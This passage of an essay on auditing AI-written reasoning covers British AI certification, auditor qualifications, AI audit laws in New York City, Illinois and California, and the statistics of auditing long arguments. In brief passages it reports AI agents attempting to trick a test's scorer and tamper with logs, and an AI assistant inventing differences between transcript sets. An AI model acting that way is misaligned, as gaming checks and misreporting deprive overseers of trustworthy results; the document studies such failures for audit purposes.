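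Members of BCS seem to want something close to reasoning audit. In September, the institute's deputy president, Emma Logan, described a survey in which 35% of members called AI the biggest skills gap. Of the skills they mentioned, she thought "the judgment to question what an AI system produces" was much more important than building AI agents (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise', says deputy president of Britain's chartered institute*). If the consortium put that ability in its framework, it would have to define it precisely enough for an examiner to test.

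### A certificate for the insurer

While the consortium focuses on people, Britain already has a working three-layer system for certifying how organisations manage AI. The insurer can serve as an example.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, is at the bottom. It sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control its AI. Suppose the insurer writes an AI policy, lists its systems and their risks, puts a director in charge, and requires a manager to review and sign every reserve argument the AI system produces.

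The certifier, a company such as BSI, is in the middle and inspects the insurer. Its auditors read the policy, interview the director and ask for the review forms for 20 of the year's three thousand arguments. All 20 forms are signed. The auditors find that the insurer follows its own procedures and that these meet the standard, so the certifier issues a certificate. It returns later to check that the insurer still complies.

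UKAS is at the top and checks the certifier. According to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*, a certifier must meet both ISO/IEC 17021-1, which applies to certifiers of any management system, and ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for AI. UKAS staff also watch a certifier's auditors at work, and during the pilot they did so in Britain, the United States, China and India.

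ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), published in July 2025, covers conflicts of interest, the auditors' technical competence, complaints, and how to suspend a certificate. Of its 31 pages, 14 are about audit time, including worked examples of how to calculate it. AI reasoning auditors could usefully copy this, because a common rule on time makes it harder for a firm to win clients by offering a quicker, cheaper and worse audit.

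Suppose one of the 20 forms belongs to the argument about the $500 million of reserves. The manager spent ten minutes on it, found it persuasive and signed. The certifier confirms the signature, and UKAS confirms that the certifier did its job properly. Everyone has followed the rules and the insurer has a valid certificate, but step 17 of the argument still contains the false assumption about how quickly claims settle, so the reserves may be too low.

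ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) quotes a warning from Esther Mallowah, the institute's head of technology policy, that ISO/IEC 42006 is not a standard for every kind of AI audit, "as can sometimes be assumed". But in March 2026, Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026) described the scheme as offering independent assurance that "AI systems meet internationally recognised governance benchmarks", which a reader could reasonably take to mean that someone had tested the systems.

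In DSIT's 2024 research, most users of assurance wanted to protect their reputations, and members of the public looked for shortcuts such as familiar brands and quality marks. A certificate for good management serves both purposes whether or not the AI reasons well, so buyers and the public may not look for evidence about the AI's reasoning.

The certificate does have some value for a reasoning audit. An insurer that has listed its AI systems and put someone in charge of each is more likely to have kept the transcripts, and its auditor will know whom to ask about them. An auditor can't assume that transcripts exist, since the Risk.net study found that a third of banks kept no logs for their generative AI.

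The scheme is also growing. UKAS gave BSI the first accreditation, and ISOQAR and LRQA have since followed. In September 2025, UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation and 12 more applying. Britain was therefore building this layer of assurance faster than the others, even though it examines the AI system's output the least.

### Certificates for people

Individuals can already get certificates in AI auditing and AI governance. ISACA, an international association for people who audit computer systems, offers one called Advanced in AI Audit. Candidates must already hold a recognised auditing qualification. ISACA first accepted its own certificate for information systems auditors, the internal auditors' certificate and the American public accountants' licence. It later added six more, including the British chartered certified accountants' qualification (ISACA, *Six additional global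 credentials now included among prerequisites*).

The exam has 90 questions in three areas, and governance and risk make up a third of it, according to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*. *ISACA AAIA*, a datasheet for the cybersecurity company Check Point's course on the exam, adds that the questions are multiple choice and that candidates have 150 minutes and need 450 on a scale from 200 to 800 to pass.

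That leaves 100 seconds per question. Someone who reads 250 words a minute could read about 400 words in that time, with no time left to think. If each of the insurer's forty steps took 50 words, reading the argument once would take eight minutes. A multiple-choice question can test whether a candidate knows that claims data may contain a backlog, or can spot a fault in a short passage, but not whether the candidate would notice the backlog in a long, fluent argument that never mentions it.

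The IAPP, an association that began with privacy professionals, certifies people in AI governance. Its exam is also multiple choice, and candidates needed no prior qualification when it launched in 2024, which makes sense for a certificate aimed at a wide range of staff who manage AI. In September 2026 the association also published a guide to jobs in the field, Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which separates the executives who are accountable for AI from the professionals who do the work. DSIT thought the IAPP's certificate might supply some of the skills AI auditors need, along with training in cybersecurity, data science and internal audit.

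Neither certificate requires a candidate to read a long AI-written argument and its transcript and decide whether the conclusion holds. Both are evidence of general knowledge, and ISACA's is also evidence of auditing experience because candidates must already hold other qualifications. DSIT found in 2025 that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance, and that the certificates' quality was hard to establish.

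Some employers rely more on practice. EY, one of the four largest accountancy firms, tries AI on its own systems before offering it to clients, partly so that its staff learn how people build and govern such systems. Gareth James, an EY partner, told the ICAEW conference that anyone who assures an AI system should at least have used one and helped to build one. Building a system would teach an auditor a good deal about how it fails, but less about how motor claims settle.

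### Accountants or a new profession

Accountants can argue that assurance is already a profession, and that AI is just another subject for it to examine. They have an international standard, ISAE 3000, for assurance on subjects other than past financial results. Mallowah thinks accountants can apply it to AI, though she says in ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) that people still debate how far it is sufficient.

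*We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) makes the fullest case for applying accountants' existing assurance rules to AI. Shea Brown's firm, BABL AI, sells AI audits, so he has an interest in the rules but isn't defending the large accountancy firms' business. He worries that people who design AI assurance from scratch will produce weaker versions of the rules on independence, evidence and reporting that accountants settled long ago.

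ISAE 3000 separates the parties to an audit. For the reserve argument, the insurer would be the responsible party, and whoever measures the reserves against the criteria would be the evaluator. The board might commission the audit, an independent practitioner would carry it out, and the regulator would rely on the report. This separation shows that the AI system can't be responsible for anything, so the insurer has to adopt the argument as its own before anyone can audit it.

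The practitioner then needs suitable criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The reasoning is good" would fail these requirements, while "Each assumption about settlement speed is explicit and supported by data from the past twelve months" would come much closer to meeting them.

Practitioners can give two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, they state that, in their opinion, the argument meets the criteria. With limited assurance, they state only that they found nothing to suggest that it doesn't. Limited assurance is cheaper, but it is worth little unless someone has measured how often the practitioner finds faults. Suppose an argument has a 50% chance of containing one serious error, and the practitioner detects 29% of such errors, as the journal reviewers in the BMJ trial did, and raises no false alarms. If the practitioner finds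 nothing, the chance of an error falls only to about 42%.

The European Union has tried this approach on a large scale. Its Digital Services Act requires independent audits of very large online platforms, including the algorithms that recommend and moderate content, and the European Commission based the audit method on ISAE 3000. According to Brown, the large accountancy firms handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had assessed its risks and followed its policies. Auditors struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria to judge them by, and each audit firm had to develop its own.

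Brown concludes that the framework worked and the criteria were missing. That is a fair reading, but it concedes more to the other side than it may seem to, because an audit of reasoning depends mostly on the criteria and the skill to apply them. An auditor can be independent, document everything and write an exemplary report without noticing a false step in the reasoning.

He also accepts that the standard needs new guidance for systems whose output varies from one run to the next. Financial statements stay the same each time an auditor opens them, but the insurer's system might write a different argument tomorrow. He asks how large a sample would be enough. To claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the system's arguments are unsound, an auditor would have to check about 300 at random and find every one sound. At 20 hours each, that would take 6,000 hours, or three working years.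 This calculation assumes that the auditor never misses a fault.

The case for a new profession rests mainly on competence. ICAEW itself points out that even an audit of AI management needs skills that one person doesn't naturally combine, including law, ethics, auditing and technical knowledge of AI. Brown adds that the firms best able to test AI systems often lack training in assurance, while those with the training often lack the technical ability. Dan Howl of BCS has suggested that all these specialists could belong to a single "Chartered Institute of AI Assurance", which would at least make clear whom they answered to.

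Supporters of a new profession also worry that a few firms will dominate it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, quoted by Brown, wants a field that is "plural rather than in the hands of a few consultancies". The concern has a precedent in credit rating, where three agencies kept almost all of the market after their worst failure. No accountancy body is among the consortium's founding members, although its vice-chair, Sharron Gunn, the chief executive of BCS, is a chartered accountant.

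The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because accountants mostly defend a way of conducting audits, while the reformers mostly want to change who is qualified to do them. Britain could adopt ISAE 3000 as the standard for conducting audits and still require new qualifications for auditors. Life insurance offers a precedent, since the regulator required auditors to take advice from a reviewing actuary after Equitable Life failed. An accountancy firm could likewise sign the report on the insurer's argument, provided a named specialist in motor claims had judged the forty steps and could refuse to support the opinion.

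## AI auditor laws in Illinois, California and New York City

The British government is preparing a profession of AI assurance but doesn't yet require anyone to hire its members. New York City and Illinois have passed laws that require AI audits, although no profession yet exists to carry them out. California has set rules for AI auditors but requires no new audits. New York City's law has applied since July 2023, so researchers can study the audits done under it. Illinois and California passed their laws in 2026, and most of the provisions on auditors take effect in 2028 and 2029.

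### New York City's bias audits

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs or promotions. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, an employer may use such a tool only if someone has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

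*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the calculation. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, so the women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

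If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide a serious disparity among the top scorers. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 250 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the top 50, and 40 of those are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

Missing data can also hide a problem. In the first example, suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced two of them. If all 20 were women, the true ratio would be 0.7. Gerchick and colleagues found that, when they allowed for missing data, many of the tools with acceptable published ratios could breach the four-fifths rule.

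The audit also leaves out the reasons for each decision. A tool that picked candidates at random from a large pool would get ratios close to 1.

New York City requires the auditor to be independent and have no financial stake in the employer or the outcome. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Most employers lease their tools, so neither they nor the auditor can normally see the vendor's training data or how the tool works inside.

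### How many employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search 391 employers' websites for audits a few months after the law took effect. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. New York City's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers could use the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how each described its hiring process. An employer might also use no such tool, or might have posted its audit somewhere hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can't tell whether a missing audit is a breach.

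The published results are weak evidence that hiring tools in general treat groups equally, even though 96% of the 386 impact ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. Employers had a reason not to publish bad results, because a ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected candidate sue. A discrimination case can cost much more than the fine for posting nothing, which is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year.

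Gerchick and colleagues searched for longer and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, by November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. New York City keeps no central collection of the reports, and some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, which made it hard to see whether a tool had improved.

In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had mishandled complaints and made mistakes when reviewing employers' compliance. It also had trouble identifying breaches when employers hadn't disclosed their use of AI or posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Enforcement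 depends on complaints, which candidates can't make if they don't know that an employer used an AI tool.

In *NYC Local Law 144*, a reference page from a company in the bias audit business, Langley (2026) reports that the city found one problem among 32 companies while the state's auditors found at least 17. Langley also reports that three firms wrote more than half of the published audits, so the new market is already fairly concentrated. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

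### What Illinois requires from 2028

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, concerns the companies that build the most powerful models. Its audit rule applies to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

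Each of these companies must publish a framework that explains how it manages catastrophic risks, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. The Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. California and New York already require similar frameworks, but Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* notes that those states only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York's legislature also passed an audit requirement but dropped it in later negotiations, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work*.

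A large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large developer. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the Act's section on frameworks, describes any material deviations, and assesses the company's internal controls. The report must explain the auditor's methods and list everyone who worked on the audit. The lead auditor must sign it, so a named person answers for the result, as with an actuary's opinion.

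The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. An accountancy firm could meet that part of the test by hiring a few specialists. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the Act doesn't name any.

Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. An auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient, as rating agencies do when borrowers pay them. The Act doesn't limit how many years an auditor can serve or how much of its income can come from one developer.

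The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, but the developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These limits would matter a great deal to an auditor studying an agent's transcripts, which are too long for people to read unaided. The developer would have to provide a way to analyse them by machine on site, and could decide which model the auditor used.

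Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's attorney general and its emergency management agency. It can remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must describe and justify the cuts as far as it safely can. Only the developer has to keep the full version. If an unredacted copy reaches the state, the Act exempts it from freedom of information requests, but the state has no express right to demand one. An official who suspected that the cuts hid a bad finding might therefore have to rely on the developer's explanation. By contrast, the SEC's staff read a sample of rating agencies' own files every year.

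A developer that has no audit, or doesn't follow its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with just over $500 million in revenue, the first penalty would be at most about 0.2% of revenue, and for the largest developers it would be a far smaller share. The penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who carelessly approved a company would face none under the Act.

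### Whether Illinois requires auditors who don't exist

In May 2026, the trade association NetChoice (2026) told Illinois legislators that developers couldn't obey the audit rule. It argued that frontier model safety had no auditing standards, certified auditors or agreed method, yet companies would face fines for failing to hire an auditor. It asked the state to remove the rule, or at least to first study whether suitable auditors and standards could exist in time. Some of its other complaints concern terms that aren't in the final Act, such as "unreasonable catastrophic risk".

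James and Chase Malackowski want the audits but agree that there is no profession to do them. In *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (The Korea Times, 2026), they point out that the Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. They run an AI assurance company, so they would gain from a larger market. They think accountancy firms know how to check a company against its stated controls but have yet to combine this with expertise in frontier models, while specialist testing organisations have that expertise but don't do compliance audits.

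The Malackowskis add that many of these organisations have research relationships with developers, which they say the Act forbids, but the Act forbids financial interests, not research relationships. A nonprofit like METR might qualify, but the Act doesn't define "financial interest", so someone would have to decide whether the free credits METR accepted from OpenAI count as one.

Illinois law requires less of auditors than the objectors suggest, though they are right that the field is young. For example, a developer's framework might promise that staff will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and that the head of safety will sign the results before release. An auditor can check whether the tests took place and when the head of safety signed. According to Brown, large accountancy firms have already handled such procedural questions well in their audits of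 online platforms in the European Union.

Developers can therefore probably find an auditor by 2028. The NYU Stern Center also argues that developers have enough time to prepare, because the audits begin almost eighteen months after the governor signed the Act. That is long enough for an accountancy firm to draw up a procedure and hire specialists, but not to train many new experts, judging by how long actuaries take to qualify.

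NetChoice makes a better argument when it warns that the audits could become "theater". New York City's experience supports this. Its law quickly created a market for audits, but the audits covered only a narrow question and the city rarely noticed problems. The same could happen in Illinois if auditors confirm signatures and dates and the public takes that to mean a model is safe.

Waiting for a profession to develop first has a drawback too, because few auditors will train for work that nobody has to buy. Britain's slower approach hasn't yet produced a code or a skills framework. Illinois could reduce the risk by having someone compare the first year's reports and publish the methods that worked. The emergency management agency has to report on safety and recommend changes to the Act by January 1, 2029, which would be a good time to do this.

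### California's designated auditors

California's governor signed two AI auditor laws on September 9, 2026. One of them, SB 813, creates the title of independent verification organization (IVO) for AI auditors that the state recognises as expert in assessing the risks of AI (final text in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028, to decide who qualifies.

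An applicant must describe its qualifications and the tests, measures and methods it proposes to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the auditor reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The process resembles accreditation because a public authority vouches for the auditor's competence.

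The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation. It must consider failures to follow standards, false statements in applications or audit reports, conflicts of interest, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the auditor's integrity, objectivity or competence. An auditor who approved a badly flawed system could lose its designation for conduct that casts doubt on its competence, if someone discovered the flaw. The law allows but does not require the agency to test applicants on material with known faults.

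Working groups will advise on the criteria, and they must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology well, but they will help set standards for auditors their employers may later hire.

No company has to hire an IVO. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, whether an audit followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but doesn't decide the case. Under an early version of the bill, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified the model, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise.

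That presumption would have given developers a strong reason to buy certificates and to look for lenient certifiers. Removing it was sensible because nobody can yet measure how good the certifiers are. But its removal leaves companies with little reason to pay for an IVO unless customers or insurers ask for one, or another law requires it.

### California's register and its conduct rules

The other Californian law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors in general. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to open a public register of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", which examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law.

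To register, an auditor gives its contact details, the laws it audits against, any certificates it holds, a description of its services and the procedure it follows. If it claims that its methods are accurate or reliable, it must describe the basis for the claim. This could encourage auditors to measure how many faults they find, but an auditor can avoid the requirement by making no such claims. Auditors don't have to pass an examination, and the website must state that registration isn't an endorsement by California.

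The rules on conduct are more demanding:

- An auditor can't audit a company if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and can't evaluate its own work.
- People working on an audit can't seek or accept a job with the company while the audit is under way.
- Someone who had a material role in the subject of the audit as the company's employee can't help to audit it for the next 12 months.
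- The team as a whole must have the knowledge and skills the audit needs.
- The report must state what the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the evidence or access.
- The auditor must keep the records that support its results for at least ten years.

The duty to report gaps is probably the most useful of these, because an auditor may receive only part of the records, as OpenAI's outside investigators did at first.

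An earlier version of California's law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law lets them start as soon as the audit ends, although they can't discuss the job before then. The change weakens the law because auditors may favour a future employer, as some credit rating analysts did. California could have let auditors take these jobs but required a review of their recent audits, as US rules do for analysts' ratings.

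AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This avoids the problem NetChoice saw in Illinois, but until such standards exist, each auditor has to choose its own.

Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register after giving it a chance to respond, and refer the case to the attorney general. For licensed accountants, the state's accountancy board handles violations, and the law treats those who follow their profession's rules as meeting its requirements on independence, competence and the contents of reports. This spares accountants a second set of rules on conflicts of interest, but the board would need expertise in AI to judge whether an accountant had done a poor AI audit.

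### The laws side by side

| Law | What the auditor examines | Who qualifies | Who pays | Who checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool favours people of each sex and race | An independent expert with no financial stake | The employer | The city polices employers, not auditors |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Whether a large developer follows the Act and its own framework | A firm with "demonstrated competence" and no financial interest in the developer | The developer | The Act names nobody |
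| California, SB 813 | The risks of an AI system, or its controls | An auditor that the state designates as expert | The company under assessment, if it chooses to hire one | The Government Operations Agency |
| California, AB 1405 | Controls that an AI system needs under state law | Any registered auditor whose team has the necessary skills | Usually the company under audit | The same agency, or the accountancy board for accountants |

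None of these laws requires anyone to judge whether a particular AI-written argument supports its conclusion. The law firm Akerman compares the Illinois law to US securities law because the Illinois law makes companies disclose their plans without letting the state decide which models or outputs are good. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance and internal controls.

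Illinois's law comes closest to requiring auditors to check an AI system's reasoning. One clause that the auditor has to cover forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer states that its new model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, and relies on a 60-page analysis that an AI system wrote. To decide whether the statement is false, an auditor might have to work through the analysis. But the clause excuses statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. An auditor could also conclude, without looking so closely, that the developer complied "substantially".

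The insurer could operate under all four laws and still have a false assumption at step 17. If it used a scoring tool to recruit claims handlers in New York City, an auditor would compare the scores by race and sex. In Illinois, an auditor would check the company that built the insurer's model. If California required insurers to have someone review AI-written reserve arguments, a registered auditor could confirm that the insurer had such a procedure, even if the reviews were superficial. An actuary who checked the forty steps would probably not need to register, because checking them isn't an audit of controls.

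More audit laws are likely. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, and others introduced a bipartisan federal bill in July 2026. Illinois already allows a federal law to replace its own if it requires independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" and of its incident reporting, on terms at least roughly as strict. Read literally, this means auditing the assessment itself, which is an argument. But since the federal requirements need only match those in Illinois, an audit of whether the developer followed its procedures would probably be enough.

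## The skills the cases call for, and how to test them

Illinois will require AI auditors to have "demonstrated competence", but the law barely describes what they must be able to do. The cases so far suggest that they need seven skills. In the table, a domain expert is someone who knows the subject, such as an actuary who has worked on motor claims, and a reasoning specialist is someone trained to find faults in arguments on any subject.

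| Skill | Where it made a difference | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the domain | Five physicists saw that OpenAI's formal theorem was too weak to establish Yang–Mills theory | Domain expert |
| Breaking an argument into checkable steps | JPMorgan's reviewers examined a risk model's method much more closely than the spreadsheet that ran it | Either |
| Statistics and sampling | The investigators of OpenAI's agents traced 100 random messages to confirm that their final set of transcripts was nearly complete | Reasoning specialist |
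| Directing and checking AI assistants | An AI agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and the investigators took some time to notice | Reasoning specialist |
| Testing a system by changing its inputs | The investigators couldn't run the main model, so they couldn't test whether the agents' stated motives were the real ones | Reasoning specialist, often with an engineer |
| Resisting a fluent argument | Dermatologists gave up 17 of 48 right answers after an AI system gave a wrong one | Everyone involved |
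| Writing a limited opinion | The Yang–Mills committee marked the last of OpenAI's material as unassessed and listed the known problems | Whoever signs |

Domain knowledge is the hardest of these to replace. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI checker on 21 samples of research-level mathematics. Examining one step at a time let the checker reject all the invalid proofs, including some with errors that whole-proof checkers tend to miss. Its failures came from unfamiliarity with the field's conventions, such as properties that specialists take for granted. An auditor new to insurance could likewise reject a sound step because it left out something every actuary would assume.

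The auditor also has to learn the details of each case. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages for a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit that it was the name of an agent that had been organising much of the work.

An auditor who uses AI assistants has to check the errors they flag and look for the ones they miss. For *ARBOR* (2026), four language-model researchers examined steps that a program had marked as reasoning failures. They reached a decision on 176 steps and confirmed 110 as failures, so more than a third of the 176 were false alarms. For some other steps, they couldn't tell from the text whether the model had made the mistake.

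A limited opinion includes only claims that the work supports. For example, Wijk and colleagues found that their AI classifier was bad at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scorer from attempts to tamper with logs, so they reported the two as one category. The insurer's auditor might write that the estimate follows from its assumptions, that recent data support four of the five most important ones, and that nobody checked whether the claims records were complete.

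### One person or a team

One person could learn to break down arguments, draw samples, direct AI assistants and write opinions, but few could also know motor claims, cancer drugs and credit law. The smallest sensible team is therefore a domain expert and a reasoning specialist, with an engineer available when they need to rerun the system.

Auditors working together shouldn't simply divide the argument between them. In an experiment described by the Journal of Accountancy, 35 managers and 39 seniors (the rank below) from one accounting firm reviewed a set of invented audit papers. Those who did a specialised part of the review took longer and made more errors than those who did all of it.

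*Error Detection by Industry‐Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (Owhoso, Messier and Lynch, 2002) found that audit seniors caught more mechanical errors and managers caught more conceptual ones. People working alone, with their findings pooled, caught more of the mechanical errors than real teams did. The domain expert and the reasoning specialist should therefore each read the whole argument and write down its faults before they talk.

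### Auditing a 200-step argument

Suppose the insurer's AI system writes a 200-step argument for buying a smaller rival. It values the rival at $340 million, and the asking price is $300 million. The auditor has 30 hours, enough to spend half an hour on each of 60 steps.

The auditor could pick the 60 steps at random. Auditors call this discovery sampling when they look for rare problems, such as fraud, among many similar records. If 1% of the steps in the system's arguments are faulty, the probability that *n* random steps are all sound is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. An auditor who samples 299 steps from many arguments therefore has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty step.

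The auditor also has to notice the fault. The US audit regulator, the PCAOB, warns in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, that an auditor can examine every item and still miss a misstatement. If the auditor spots only half the faults, each sampled step has a 0.5% chance of revealing one, and the required sample grows to 598 steps.

Even at an error rate of 1% per step, a 200-step argument would contain two faulty steps on average, and if faults were independent, 87% of such arguments would contain at least one. Ordinary compliance audits often tolerate higher rates. HUD, the US housing department, suggests a minimum sample of 65 for an important requirement when the auditor can tolerate failures in 5% of cases. At that rate, a 200-step argument would contain ten faulty steps on average.

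The insurer, however, needs to know about this particular argument rather than the average one. Suppose one of its 200 steps has a fatal fault. A random sample of 60 steps has a 30% chance of including that step, and an auditor who spots half the faults in the steps they check would find it 15% of the time. A random sample must be large to catch a single fault reliably. GAO's *Statistical Sampling*, a guide from the US Congress's audit office, shows that when one item out of a total of 500 is wrong, a sample of 250 includes it only half the time. If five of the 500 were wrong, a sample of 225 would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

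Auditors can use a sample to measure how often a system makes mistakes, but to check a single argument they have to trace the steps the decision depends on. Financial auditors do something similar. Under the PCAOB standard, they examine every item that could by itself contain an intolerable error and sample the rest.

The purchase has a margin of $40 million, so the auditor works backwards from the $340 million and asks which steps could use up that margin. An assumption that 92% of the rival's customers will stay is critical if the value falls by $55 million when only 85% do. An assumption about a $1 million office lease matters only if it is one of many small choices that all raise the value. The auditor should change those choices together.

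*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) similarly distinguishes fatal errors, which invalidate a proof, from recoverable errors, which a small correction can fix. Its annotators record the first fatal step and needn't list later errors, because the proof has already failed. The insurer's auditor should keep checking after finding a fatal error, because a business argument may have two independent lines of support for its conclusion, and the error may invalidate only one.

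Suppose the auditor identifies 12 critical steps and divides the 30 hours equally among them, spending two and a half hours on each. If there is a 90% chance that the fatal step is among the 12, and the longer examination catches it 80% of the time, the auditor finds it 72% of the time. These figures are invented, but tracing would still beat the random sample if the 90% were only 20%.

People often disagree about which steps matter. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people AI reasoning in six formats and asked which step led most directly to the answer. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between 0.11 and 0.37, depending on the format. The reasoning was only about four steps long. Two auditors should therefore choose the critical steps separately, then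 check every step either of them chose.

Auditors can also use the system itself to find which steps matter. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) restarted a small reasoning model 100 times from each sentence of its traces to see which sentences changed the answer. Sentences that set a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than calculations. This suggests that auditors should look closely at the points where an argument chooses its approach. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so testing one of average length could take about 14,000 runs. And if the model makes the same false assumption in every run, the auditor never sees what happens without it.

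Neither method reveals an omitted step. The PCAOB points out that an auditor can't find missing entries by sampling the recorded ones, and has to start from a source that would include them. For example, shipping documents can reveal sales that a company never recorded. The insurer's auditor could search court records for lawsuits against the rival and check whether the argument mentions them.

### An entry test

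An entry test could consist of 80 AI-written arguments, half of them sound and half with one serious error planted in each. Candidates wouldn't know the proportion. For each argument, they would say whether it was sound, explain any fault they found, and state how confident they were.

A candidate who finds 28 of the 40 errors scores 70%. The standard error of that score is the square root of 0.7 × 0.3 / 40, or about 7 points, so the 95% margin is about 14 points either way. If the pass mark were 28, a candidate whose true detection rate was 60% would pass about one time in eight. Halving the margin would take 160 errors. At an hour per argument, even the 40-error test would take two working weeks, so examiners might spread it over a period of supervised work.

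Examiners could save time by planting several errors in each argument, but finding one error might lead a candidate to the next. The score would then be less precise than one based on the same number of errors planted in separate arguments.

The test includes sound arguments to measure false alarms. Without them, a candidate could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. Suppose Anna finds 28 of the 40 errors and wrongly rejects 4 of the 40 sound arguments, while Ben finds 32 and wrongly rejects 20. If each then reviewed 1,000 real arguments, 100 of them faulty, at the same rates, Anna would reject 70 faulty arguments and 90 sound ones. Ben would reject 80 faulty ones and 450 sound ones, and with so many false alarms the insurer would soon stop listening to him.

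*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reports both recall and precision for AI checkers. Recall is the share of real errors that a checker finds, and precision is the share of its objections that are right. In the example, Anna has a recall of 70% and a precision of 44%, while Ben has 80% and 15%. The examiner should publish both figures, because an employer's choice between them depends on how much harm missed errors and wrong objections would do.

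Lim and colleagues ran a small test of this kind, with both faulty and sound reasoning. Depending on the format, participants found the faulty step 52% to 95.5% of the time and raised false alarms on 7.7% to 20.8% of the sound examples. The format most people preferred, which sets out a plan and then carries it out, had one of the highest false-alarm rates. Simple step-by-step reasoning gave the best results on both measures. Examiners should therefore use the formats that auditors will meet at work. They shouldn't expect such high scores on arguments fifty times as long.

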